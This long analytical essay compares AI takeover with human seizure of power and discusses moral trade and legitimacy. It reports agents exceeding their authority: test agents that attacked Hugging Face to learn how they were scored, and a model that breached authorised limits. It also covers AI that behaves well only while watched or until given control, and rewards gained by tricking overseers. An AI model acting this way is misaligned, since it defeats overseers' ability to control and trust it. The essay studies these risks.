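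Graders might also reject correct answers because they look strange, and the podcast discussed the risk that this could lock in something mediocre. Suppose the correct answer to a moral question is strange and half of the candidate systems give it. If graders keep 90% of the systems with familiar answers and 30% of those with strange ones in each round, fewer than 4% of the systems left after three rounds will have the correct answer. The same filter would be very useful if most strange answers were mistakes. Graders can't tell which situation they are in without already knowing a good deal about the answer.

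In another Forethought interview, Wei Dai and Moorhouse discussed whether people must understand how philosophy works before they can trust AI systems with it, and whether such systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. Humans invented philosophy without a teacher, and most philosophers would say that the subject has made some progress since. There is much less evidence that AI systems can make philosophical progress beyond the ideas in the human writing used to train them. This is a reason to wait for better evidence, though it doesn't show that AI systems will fail. The objection would be weaker if AI systems had a record of producing new arguments that won over sceptical philosophers.

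In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI systems to become capable of the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He thinks it plausible that ethics has no single correct method and that ours depends on facts about human psychology. If so, teaching an AI ethics might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them physics. A system that excelled in every domain with checkable answers could still extend our moral ideas in ways we would reject.

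Manipulation is one of his examples of a question that could have permanent consequences. A superintelligence may know that humans will give one answer if it explains a choice one way and the opposite answer if it explains it another way. It can't ask them which explanation is fair, because their answer would also depend on how it phrased that question, so it must already understand manipulation well. This complicates Adelstein's plan to ask the systems whether there are moral truths, since a sufficiently persuasive system could convince people of either answer.

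Carlsmith would concentrate on AI systems that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and strengthen the ways civilisation already corrects itself. Such systems could make many philosophical mistakes without ruining the future, so they need a much lower standard of moral reasoning than Adelstein's systems would. Carlsmith doesn't conclude that people must solve philosophy before they build powerful AI.

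### The alignment condition and the evidence from 2026

Adelstein agrees that giving control to a misaligned AI would be extremely bad. Some of the most capable systems of 2026 have failed his test, which is to behave well in important situations where they could misbehave. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

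The two cases undermine the argument from how pleasant AI models are in conversation, because a model can give thoughtful answers about ethics and still exceed its authority when it has a task to complete. They don't show that alignment is impossible, and Adelstein doesn't claim that present systems are ready for a handoff. It is encouraging that OpenAI's internal tests revealed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, but finding a fault is much easier than proving that none remains. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million decisions. Even that figure assumes that the tests resemble the real decisions and that the system doesn't behave differently when it knows it is being tested.

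A permanent handoff would differ from every earlier test because the system would have real control for the first time. Carlsmith argues similarly that, for alignment in general, good behaviour has to carry over from safe situations to dangerous ones on the first attempt that matters. Research on a system's internal workings, the other evidence Adelstein would accept, could help because it wouldn't depend on behaviour alone.

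Adelstein says that in 500 years we will surely either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead, and he expects to find out much sooner. He reasons that a misaligned superintelligence able to overpower humanity would have done so, which makes our survival evidence of alignment. The prospect of handing over control weakens this evidence, because a misaligned AI that expected people to give it control would have little reason to risk a revolt and a strong reason to behave well until they did.

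## Control by one person or a small group

A person who commanded obedient AI systems could also seize control without relying on soldiers or officials who might refuse an order. Solving alignment might make such a coup easier, because a system that did whatever its owner wanted would help overthrow a government.

Davidson (2025) compares this danger with a takeover by misaligned AI. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note for Forethought, he thinks both are serious risks but leans towards the view that the AI takeover would be less bad.

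### What evolution and training reward

Davidson first compares a random person with a typical AI system. If power had to go to one of them, he would expect the AI to behave better. He thinks people fall far short of human moral standards, while the AI models of early 2025 seemed to him humble, kind, cooperative and more honest than most people.

He attributes the difference to what humans and AI models are rewarded for. Evolution favoured selfishness and cruelty in our ancestors whenever these helped them survive and reproduce. People also learn during their lives that they can benefit from behaving badly, since nobody can read their thoughts or watch them all day. AI models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of malice, but developers then train them further by rewarding answers that seem helpful and decent. Developers can monitor a model constantly during this training, so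 even if they sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, they can reward good behaviour far more often than any human parent or society could.

Davidson admits that a superhuman AI might earn rewards by tricking people into overrating its work. He hopes developers could deal with this in steps, using AI systems they already trust to help supervise more capable ones.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that the real problem is that an AI clever enough to take over would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards. Training would then favour kind and hostile systems equally. This objection is serious for systems that already have settled goals and understand their situation. It is weaker earlier in training, when rewards can still influence the goals, though the critic doubted that we can learn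 much about a system's later goals from its early ones.

Another participant pointed out that people often behave less well than they talk, and expected AI systems with similar incentives to do the same. Researchers have tested models in cooperation games, but the models had no money to gain or lose. The incidents of 2026, in which capable systems exceeded their authority, make this concern harder to dismiss.

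### What a seizure of power reveals

Davidson then considers the people and AI systems that would take over the world, since random people and typical AI systems don't. We know roughly how human values vary, and most people like happiness, games, love and friendship. We know much less about the values of future AI systems, so our estimates of them should be more spread out, with more extreme cases, including extremely bad ones.

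Suppose V measures how good a future someone's values would produce. The average human scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation among humans. A negative score means doing worse than an average human would, which need not be worse than extinction. If V follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and only those who score below some threshold t seize power, their average score is

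E[V | V < t] = μ − σ · φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (t − μ)/σ

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the proportion of the area under the curve to the left of a. Suppose AI systems have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is −1 for both groups. For humans, a is −1 and φ(a)/Φ(a) is about 1.53, so those who seize power score about −1.53 on average. For AI systems, a is −0.75 and the ratio is about 1.33, so those that seize power score about 0.5 − 2 × 1.33, or −2.16, on average. In this example, AI systems have a higher average score than humans overall, but those that seize power have a lower average score than the humans who do.

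Davidson argues that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only partly on their long-term goals. An agent that judged actions purely by their results would want control of the world even if its goals were excellent. An AI takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

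We can model this with a second trait, respect for rules, and assume that only those more than one standard deviation below their group's average on that trait seize power. If the correlation between the trait and V is ρ, the average score of those who seize power is μ − ρ · σ · 1.53. Suppose ρ is 0.6 for humans, because people who ignore rules often care little about others, and 0.3 for AI systems.

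| | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average V of the whole group | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average V of those who seize power, if bad values cause the seizure | −1.53 | −2.16 |
| Average V of those who seize power, if disregard for rules causes it | −0.92 | −0.42 |

The order has reversed, but it would reverse again if the correlation for AI systems, which nobody has measured, were above about 0.46.

Davidson expects a low correlation because teaching an AI to accept correction may involve difficulties that don't arise in teaching it good values. However, developers try to instil both through the same training, so a flaw in it could spoil both. Several people in the discussion made a similar point by distinguishing worlds where alignment is easy from worlds where it is hard. Suppose the two are equally likely. In the easy worlds, AI has a 5% chance of taking over and scores −0.42 if it does. In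 the hard worlds, it has a 60% chance and scores −3. Given a takeover, the chance that we are in a hard world is about 92%, and the expected score is −2.80. Anyone who gives much credence to hard worlds should therefore reject Davidson's conclusion, even if he is right about the easy ones.

Safeguards also affect the comparison. If developers guarded against AI takeover so well that only systems two standard deviations below average on respect for rules could succeed, the AI score would fall from −0.42 to −0.92, about the same as the human score. Security also influences which people could take over. One commenter worried that if companies fail to protect their models from theft, the new owner would be someone able and willing to break into a large corporation or a government. With better security, less alarming people would control the AI.

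### How strange an AI's goals might be

The assumed range of possible AI values is wide partly because those values could be alien to us. Davidson doubts they would be, because he thinks the world divides naturally into broad concepts that humans and AI systems both learn. On his view, an AI that escaped human control would probably still pursue goals we could recognise and mostly approve of.

A critic replied that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers wanted. Another participant answered that this is mainly evidence about whether AI systems will care about what we tell them to, whereas Davidson had claimed that their goals would fit human concepts. The critic accepted the point and agreed that researchers can usually work out what a system has learned in simple cases, such as when it identifies rulers instead of tumours. But the critic expected the mistaken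 goals of more complex systems to be harder for people to understand, while admitting having no strong evidence for this. The example is still a problem for Davidson's argument, because a goal can be easy to understand and have no value at all, as with making paperclips.

Davidson also thinks people exaggerate one difference between AI takeover and human takeover, which is that an AI's values might change beyond recognition as it learned more. Human rulers would make new discoveries too, and these could change their values. A thousand years ago, people might have said that only God was good, though they also loved friends and stories, and their stated morality didn't survive later discoveries.

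### Cruelty and competence

A human ruler might enjoy hurting people or want revenge on old enemies. Davidson thinks this is much less likely with AI, because a system with alien goals would have no reason to value anyone's pain and developers will try not to reward sadism. An indifferent AI could still cause suffering as a by-product, but a sadist would seek the worst suffering possible and could use superintelligent AI to find it. Suppose a ruler would usually achieve a future worth 0.1, on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1, but had a 2% chance of creating one worth −5. That 2% chance would cancel the entire expected value of the ruler's control.

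Davidson suggests that ruthless people might behave better once their power was secure. They often harm others to get ahead, and someone who already ruled an extremely rich world would have less to gain from doing so. This is plausible for a ruler driven by ambition, but it gives no reason to expect a ruler's hatred to fade.

Davidson also considers competence very important. An AI that overpowered humanity would have to be extremely capable, so he expects it to avoid disastrous errors. A human might respond badly to threats, make rash commitments or fail to control a technology that let small groups destroy civilisation. He accepts that a human who followed AI advice could do just as well, and anyone who took over the world with AI would presumably have excellent advice available. The AI's advantage therefore depends on how often a human ruler would ignore that advice. The value of competence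 also depends on the ruler's goals, since an AI that flawlessly defended a worthless civilisation would only make it last longer.

### Training on automated tasks

Davidson himself makes the most important qualification to his optimism, which he based on models whose later training mainly taught them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Developers are running out of internet text, and he expects them to train future systems largely on games, programming and AI research, with software scoring the results. Such training would reward whatever made a system productive. A system might come to care about having a clear plan, making progress every minute, writing tidy code and doing only what the task strictly required, and might even come to dislike seeing a clock that showed it was running late.

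An AI with these drives could waste much of the future on things humans would find pointless. Davidson still expects some of the training in kindness to work, so the AI would have a mixture of goals and create a lot of value. That might be enough on an easygoing view, but on a fussy view a civilisation that pursued both kindness and tidy code could easily lose nearly all the value it could have had.

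In the calculation based on respect for rules, the AI scores better than the human only because its starting average is higher. If automated training lowered that average from 0.5 to 0, AI and human takeovers would be equally bad, and if it lowered it to −0.5, the AI would score −1.42 and the human −0.92. METR reported that the motive for the Hugging Face attack was to learn how a test was scored, which fits this warning better than the earlier picture of patient, selfless assistants.

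Davidson expects the balance to vary between industries. AI counsellors and teachers would probably get a lot of training in kindness, while systems for logistics or engineering might get very little. He suggests training an AI programmer in a simulated company, where evaluators would sometimes check how it treated its colleagues and customers. This sounds worthwhile whichever kind of takeover is worse, because it could make an AI both less likely to seize power and kinder if it did.

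### Why a human ruler might still be better

Many readers weren't persuaded. After reading the arguments, one thought a human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. A participant who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering, said the question often came up there. This person recalled that several people who had considered it thought human takeover was probably the better of the two.

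One commenter argued that once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people. A ruler who wanted everyone's love or fear would need people to feel it, while an AI might have no use for people.

An opponent answered that a ruler might prefer AI companions to people, because developers could make them funnier, braver and more attractive than any human. A ruler who cared nothing for other people could then replace those people with AIs. Hitler protected his inner circle, but he also needed their cooperation. The opponent thought that if Hitler could easily have replaced anyone on Earth with a being he liked better, he might well have killed over 95% of humanity. The reply was that even this would be very different from extinction, because the survivors might one day create a better society.

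Whether they could do so depends on how quickly the ruler became secure. A human can die or have a change of heart, but a ruler would surely ask AI advisers how to prevent both. The possibility of recovery therefore matters most in the early years. If a new ruler had a 5% chance of losing power each year for 20 years and could not be removed after that, the total chance of losing power would be about 64%. A misaligned superintelligence might never have such a vulnerable period.

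Even if rule by one person would be better than a takeover by misaligned AI, we shouldn't necessarily welcome it as protection. Suppose broadly shared human control is worth 0.4, one person's rule 0.2 and an AI takeover 0.05. A human coup that ruled out an AI takeover would be an improvement only if the chance of an AI takeover without the coup were above about 57%. That threshold would be higher if the coup made AI more dangerous, which it might well do, since the plotters would need AI systems that could hide their loyalties from everyone else.

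### Whether the ruler would listen

A ruler with bad values might still improve them. If reflection led most people to the right moral view and made them want to act on it, even a dictator would have a good chance of creating a near-best future. Forethought reports that a surprising number of readers of its drafts on moral convergence believed this. The doubts about convergence apply to dictators as much as to anyone else, and a dictator is also less likely than most people to reflect honestly.

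One reason is selection. Suppose that 20% of people would sincerely let careful reflection change their deepest values, and that everyone else is five times as likely to seize power. Then only about 5% of those who seized power would be willing to do this. The numbers are invented, but it seems likely that someone who conquers the world will be unusually sure of being right.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* says that a lone ruler might also be surrounded only by yes-men who depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill. AI systems could disagree more freely, but the ruler would choose how they behaved and might prefer flattery. Even good arguments might not persuade the ruler quickly. Forethought's essay on convergence compares the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Someone who didn't already want to defer to a wiser version of themselves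 would have little reason to accept that version's conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *alignment to evil* questioned the assumption that a dictator's concern for others would steadily grow over time. That concern could also shrink as the dictator became more callous, or keep changing direction.

### When selfish wants run out

The best argument for optimism about a human ruler is that one person could consume only a tiny part of the available resources, even with palaces, servants and an extremely long life. What happened to the rest would depend on the ruler's ideals.

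In a simple model, even very weak ideals would determine how a ruler used nearly everything. Suppose the ruler controls the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach, keeps s of them for selfish purposes and devotes the rest to some ideal. Satisfaction from the selfish share is the natural logarithm of s, so each doubling adds the same amount, while each galaxy devoted to the ideal adds a fixed amount k. The ruler does best by keeping 1/k galaxies, because at that point one more galaxy would add equal satisfaction either way. If k is 0.001, the ruler keeps 1,000 galaxies. If the ruler cares a thousand times less about the ideal, the selfish share rises to a million galaxies, which is still only 0.005% of the total.

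This result depends on selfish satisfaction growing logarithmically. If it also grew by a fixed amount with each galaxy, the ruler would devote every galaxy to whichever use added more satisfaction per galaxy. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of someone who collects galaxies like stamps. A ruler might also want ever more shrines bearing their own image, or twice as many years of bliss.

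Even if a ruler's selfish wants can be satisfied, the ruler's ideals may be bad. A greedy ruler with a vague liking for happy people could do much more good in the long run than an austere fanatic who wanted every galaxy to obey the same scripture. So we should probably worry more about dogmatism in a possible ruler than about vanity or a love of luxury, provided the ruler isn't cruel.

One participant in the LessWrong discussion was hopeful because power-hungry people rarely have strong preferences about other galaxies. They expected the places a dictator saw every day to be bad, those close enough for regular messages to be somewhat better, and most of the universe to be pretty good. Another participant objected that many people have ugly political beliefs about how everyone should live. A perfectly selfish ruler might also send out machines to store all the matter within reach, to prolong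 his or her own life for as long as physics allowed.

The second objection is hard to answer. Most of the universe would be good only if someone else settled the distant galaxies and the ruler allowed it. Even a ruler indifferent to those galaxies might not allow it, because a ruler who feared rivals would have a reason to forbid independent settlements.

### Fixing one person's moral view

Moral uncertainty is not a simple argument against giving one person's values permanent control. Suppose there are 20 equally plausible moral views, all of them fussy, and any resources used for one are worthless on the others. If value is proportional to resources, a ruler who permanently follows one of these views has a 5% chance of achieving the best future and a 95% chance of achieving nothing of value. A ruler who divided the galaxies equally among the views would be certain to achieve 5% of the best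 future's value, which is the same expected value.

The loss is much clearer when some views are easy to satisfy. Suppose we give equal credence to a fussy view that values every galaxy equally and an easygoing view that a single galaxy full of flourishing people would satisfy. A ruler certain of the fussy view might leave nothing for the easygoing one, and a ruler certain of the easygoing view might leave all the other galaxies empty. Either outcome has an expected value of about 0.5. A ruler who took both views seriously could use one galaxy for the easygoing view and the rest for the fussy one, achieving a value of nearly 1 whichever view was correct. In this example, the loss comes from the ruler's certainty, so an open-minded dictator could avoid it.

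Certainty can also lead a ruler to do things that are terrible on every other moral view. Suppose a ruler is convinced that wrongdoers deserve endless punishment and builds a civilisation to provide it. If we think there is a 5% chance that this would be the best possible future, worth 1, and a 95% chance that it would be worth −5, its expected value is −4.7. The ruler's confidence shouldn't reassure us, because people can succeed in a coup through planning and nerve without having any moral insight.

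Moral anti-realists have as much reason as realists to object to control by one person or a small group. Even after long reflection, most people's ideals would probably differ from those of whoever was in control, so the future would lose most of its value by most people's own standards.

### A small group instead of one ruler

Forethought's work on moral diversity multiplies three guesses to estimate roughly how many people would pursue the right values if they had power. Forethought calls such a person a "bodhisattva", after the Buddhist term for someone who works for the enlightenment of all beings.

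| Requirement | Share of people who meet it |
|---|---|
| A strong commitment to using most of their resources to do good | 0.1% to 50% |
| The right way of reflecting, given that commitment | 10% to 50% |
| The right initial moral intuitions, given the other two | 1% to 100% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives one person in a million, and multiplying the highest gives one in four. We can learn little about the true figure from such a wide range. The range is also for people in general, and the share is probably lower among those who would seize power.

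At a rate of one in 10,000, a single ruler chosen at random would have a 0.01% chance of being such a person. A group of ten would have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a group of a thousand about a 10% chance. These figures assume that the rulers differ from one another as much as random people do. Members of a real conspiracy would more likely be friends, colleagues or officials from the same government, so another member might widen the range of moral views only a little. The one good member would also need enough power to make the others bargain.

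A small group could still reason better than a lone ruler, because its members could contradict one another without fearing for their positions. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one ruler to between ten and a few hundred, as long as they spend time together and don't each withdraw into a circle of flatterers. Replacing one like-minded group with several that disagree could have a similar effect. A junta of politicians and AI company executives who distrusted one another might therefore reflect better than either group would alone, though taking power from everyone else would be just as wrong.

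## Control divided among many people and AI systems

If people who disagree about ethics each control some resources, they can trade and still do well by one another's standards. Dividing control widely also insures against uncertainty about which moral view is correct, because the correct view is more likely to have a supporter with resources if a million people share the galaxies than if one person owns them all. As with the 20 fussy views, division alone doesn't raise expected value when value is proportional to resources, so any gain has to come from what the owners do with their shares.

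### Trade between people who disagree

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade that is possible only because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but thinks animals don't matter morally. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to poverty charities. His small sacrifice sends several hundred extra dollars a year to the poor, and she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost.

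Direct opponents can trade too. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like.

How much trade could add to the long-run future depends on how the parties' aims fit together. Suppose Nora and Omar each own half of the resources near Earth and half of those far away. Each measures value on a scale where 1 means that all the resources they care about go to the use they like best, and value rises in proportion to resources.

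Suppose Nora and Omar each control half of the solar system and half of distant space. If Nora cares only about the solar system and Omar only about distant space, each starts with half of what matters to them. If Nora trades her half of distant space for Omar's half of the solar system, each then has nearly all of what matters to them, losing only the resources needed to make and enforce the deal.

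Now suppose Nora wants blissful lives, Omar wants wise ones, and neither sees any value in the other's ideal. They could use their halves separately and get 0.5 each. But if each would value a society of people who were both blissful and wise at 0.8, they should devote everything to creating one.

If Nora and Omar each want all the resources for a purpose the other considers worthless, and no hybrid use would serve both purposes, every galaxy Nora gains is one Omar loses. Their two values always add up to 1, so trade can't increase the total.

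| Aims | Value to each without trade | Value to each with trade |
|---|---|---|
| Nora wants the solar system, Omar wants distant space | 0.5 | Nearly 1 |
| Both like a hybrid use of everything | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Each wants everything for an incompatible use | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For someone with equal credence in Nora's view and Omar's, making either of them sole ruler has an expected value of 0.5 in all three cases. Dividing control is better in the first two cases and no worse in the third.

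People with different values can have more to trade than people with similar ones. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods. Each could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other. Trade is also easier when some people are more patient than others, or more willing to accept a claim on a distant galaxy that aliens may already have occupied.

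A small minority can gain a great deal if the majority is easy to satisfy. A multimillionaire who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them despite owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because few other people care as much. Similarly, most people might be content with a common-sense utopia throughout the Milky Way and sell their claims on other galaxies cheaply to a few totalists. Both groups would then get nearly the best future by their own standards.

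Ord shows that when a decision can't be divided, the parties may still agree to a lottery. Suppose two people working on separate projects would each achieve 1 unit of value by their own standards. If they worked together on one of the projects, its owner would value the result at 3 and the other person at 0.9. Neither would agree to simply join the other's project, but tossing a coin to choose the project has an expected value of 1.95 for each.

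Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria needs to know that Paul isn't secretly eating meat, which she might be able to check. She also needs to know that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and Paul himself may not know that. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts extremely reliable and negotiation very easy. This would deal with cheating, but no contract can prove what would have happened without it. People could also change their behaviour to attract payment. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could start eating meat just so that vegetarians would pay them to stop. Ord replies that if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them.

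### When only some people aim at the good

Trade can satisfy the correct moral view only if someone with resources holds it. Forethought considers futures in which a minority of at least one person in a million reaches the correct view and wants to use most of their resources for whatever is good. If that view is easy to satisfy, the minority needs very few resources. If it values every galaxy equally, its supporters have to compete with everyone else whose wants are unlimited, including people who want endless copies of themselves.

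Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would make up about 1% of the people with unlimited wants. If everyone with unlimited wants were equally rich and they bought up distant space, altruists would control about 1% of it, and they might disagree with one another about what is good.

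Ord is not very worried that nobody may hold the correct moral view, because he expects people's views at least to cluster near it. Trades that most people consider improvements would then usually be improvements. That is reasonable for trades about diet or charity, but on a fussy view, being nearly right may not be enough.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade does much better, even among people with unlimited wants, if they share a weak preference. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. They value a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, and they care nothing for anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, they all simulate themselves. If they all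 switch to happy civilisations, each gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 and gets a million galaxies worth 1 each, which is a thousandfold gain.

A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but each would rather have others pay for. The potential gain grows with the number of people who join in. By contrast, a hybrid can at most double what two equal parties with unlimited wants each get. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that was close to ideal for a hundred different sets of values.

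A second example shows how the distribution of wealth matters. There is $100 trillion to spend, and each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is their spending on necessities, y is their spending on simulations of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Necessities | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
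| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Someone acting alone spends the first $400 on necessities, until another dollar would add only 0.025, and spends the rest on simulations of themselves. If 10 billion people each agree to contribute a dollar, each gains 0.05 from the total, twice what a dollar of simulations would add. With only 4 billion people, each would gain 0.02, which is less than simulations would add, so they would go back to simulating themselves. The example therefore supports sharing power very widely, provided that people can coordinate.

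Coordination is difficult because each person would do best by letting everyone else pay. A contract that took effect only if everybody signed would remove that temptation, but one person could block it by refusing. Suppose instead that the contract requires signatures from 90% of a million people, and everyone expects about 91% to sign. Any one signature then has almost no chance of being decisive, so each person has a reason to keep their money.

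Advanced technology might make this worse. If people could edit their own preferences, someone who expected to be asked for money could stop caring about the shared good, and organisers would then leave them out of the deal. Organisers could announce in advance that the deal would include everyone who had ever cared, but people might rush to change their preferences before the announcement. Forethought therefore thinks taxation by a government is the best method available, at least for now. This counts against dividing space among millions of independent states.

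These conclusions depend on people's preferences. People today seem to give a roughly fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they keep doing so, neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth will affect the total given. Dividing wealth can even reduce the total if each person insists on a fixed amount for private use before funding anything shared. With 10,000 units of resources and one unit kept per person, a dictator would leave 9,999 units for the shared good, while 1,000 people would leave 9,000.

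The shared good might also be worthless or harmful. People could cooperate to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave vast regions of space as nature reserves. Or they might cooperate in smaller groups. A nationalist who values benefits to the nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone would gain more from a deal with a billion compatriots than from one with all 10 billion people. How much people care about the common good may therefore matter less than what they think it is.

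Forethought also discusses a more speculative solution, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If reality contains enormous numbers of beings who make decisions much as you do, your choice to fund a shared good is evidence that they will do the same. Someone who treats that evidence as a reason to act has no incentive to free-ride, so even a dictator might fund the shared good. But this argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on guesses about beings nobody will ever meet, so it would be a poor reason to tolerate a dictator.

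### Threats and other obstacles

The conditions that allow trade also allow extortion. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless he gives her some of his resources. Ord's reply about perverse incentives doesn't help here, because Bob can't end the threat by declining to trade.

Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of everything, and Alice threatens to spend a tenth of her half on things Bob hates. If a unit of resources spent this way is five times as bad for Bob as his own best use of it would be good, carrying out the threat would cancel half the value he could get from his own share. Giving Alice half of his resources to prevent this would leave him equally well off. Whether he refuses or gives in, he can end up far worse off than if they had never dealt with each other.

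People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried one out. Forethought admits it hasn't studied the problem closely. Little public writing on it exists, partly because researchers fear that explaining threats will encourage their use.

Forethought estimates how likely trade is to produce a mostly great future under different moral views, assuming that some people hold the correct view. The middle column below shows the estimates for the case where carrying out threats uses a small but meaningful share of resources.

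| Kind of view | Some threats carried out | Threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on value, bads subtracted from goods and given similar weight | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, bads subtracted from goods but given much more weight | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads added up separately | Unlikely, and perhaps worse than extinction | Likely |
| No upper limit, value proportional to resources | Uncertain at best | Unlikely, unless the view combines well with others |

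The right-hand column is optimistic for views that count bads heavily or separately, because on those views suffering caused by indifference could spoil the future just as easily as suffering caused by threats. Still, preventing threats would help on so many views that it is worth considerable sacrifice. Forethought also recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since the others would lose almost nothing.

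It isn't clear who could prevent threats. A legal system might ban them, but people who expected to profit from threats would have no reason to accept the ban, and Forethought isn't sure such a system would be stable. A single authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere would bring back the dangers of concentrated power.

Other obstacles could prevent good trades altogether. If only a few people have power, the correct view may have no supporters among them. Under majority rule, voters might ban something that they have little interest in but that a minority values enormously. Forethought compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as banning some of the best experiences people can buy. People might also vote to show loyalty to their group, without thinking much about the result.

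The outcome of bargaining also depends on when it happens. People who still lack ordinary comforts might give up their claims on distant galaxies to get them. Once they are rich, any remaining wants may be unlimited, in which case they would demand much more. Even a society with excellent institutions for trade could fail if competition determined its future without anyone choosing it, or if people adopted extremely catchy false ideas that discouraged further questions.

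### If nobody aims at the good

Societies sometimes achieve things that none of their members intended. Very few people have ever tried to make the whole world rich, yet it is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, largely because people pursued their own interests through trade. Forethought asks whether self-interest could produce a near-best future in the same way.

Dividing control among self-interested people might lead to a good future if total welfare were all that mattered and people could recognize good experiences as good by having them. Everyone would then tend to seek the experiences that are in fact best. But the best experiences may be so alien that no existing person could have them and remain the same person. Selfish people would also have little reason to create other happy people, and might create digital servants with poor lives.

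Almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, so if these are valuable in themselves, even a selfish civilisation will produce some value as a by-product. It will probably produce much less than a civilisation that wanted knowledge and engineering for their own sake. On a fussy view, the difference could be nearly all the value that could have been achieved.

Forethought uses a rough calculation to answer the objection that these arguments seem to recommend seizing as much power as possible, since a person whose values nobody else will ever share can rely only on themselves. Suppose that people's values don't converge and that you hold a billionth of all power. The future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth to you if you held all the power. Increasing your power a hundredfold over your lifetime would raise that fraction to about a millionth.

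In another scenario, a reasonably large share of humans, aliens and AI systems would converge. Humanity has an 80% chance of survival in this scenario and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the best possible value. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would also gain about a millionth of the best possible value. Forethought believes that someone who devotes their life to the problem can do better than this, and concludes that we should act mainly as if broad convergence were possible.

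The comparison is close enough that a modest change in the estimates could reverse it. It also treats complete personal control in the first scenario as equal in value to the best future in the second. MacAskill would give the second scenario extra weight because he expects to care more about distant galaxies if minds converge, but he calls this reason much more debatable. Someone with different preferences might favour the first scenario.

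### Legitimacy and who gets a say

The calculation also leaves out whether a seizure of power would wrong the people it excluded. A transfer of control is legitimate to the extent that the people it affects have a fair say in it, through a process they have good reason to accept. MacAskill explicitly sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. He also sees no reason to expect people with the correct moral view to be better at winning a contest of force, but that argument concerns outcomes rather than legitimacy.

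Legitimacy also matters because people can be wronged even when power over them is used well. If your relatives secretly took over your bank account, you would have a complaint even if they invested the money well. Similarly, a group that seized power and then governed brilliantly would still have taken a decision that belonged to others. Trade doesn't remove this problem. Two generals who had each conquered half the world could make a deal that benefited both, but everyone else would still have had no say in it.

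Legitimacy can also count against giving control to AI systems. Citizens who oppose rule by a benevolent dictator could object to benevolent AI rulers for the same reason, even if the AI systems gained power peacefully. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, replies, among other things, that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to better decisions. He notes that we already elect representatives and don't let children vote, and that nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should help choose which treatments to develop. He adds that wise AI systems could choose to disperse control if they found that this worked best.

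The comparison with representatives depends on how AI systems get their power and whether they can lose it. Forethought's podcast with Adelstein discussed several political forms a handoff could take, including elected AI representatives and a gradual loss of human influence that nobody voted for. Voters give up much less if they can remove an AI president at the next election.

Rival groups could also agree to hand control to AI systems because each believes the systems will take its side. This would be more legitimate than a coup, but most of the groups would be consenting to something they had misjudged. For the process to be fair, they would at least have to be told how likely they were to be disappointed.

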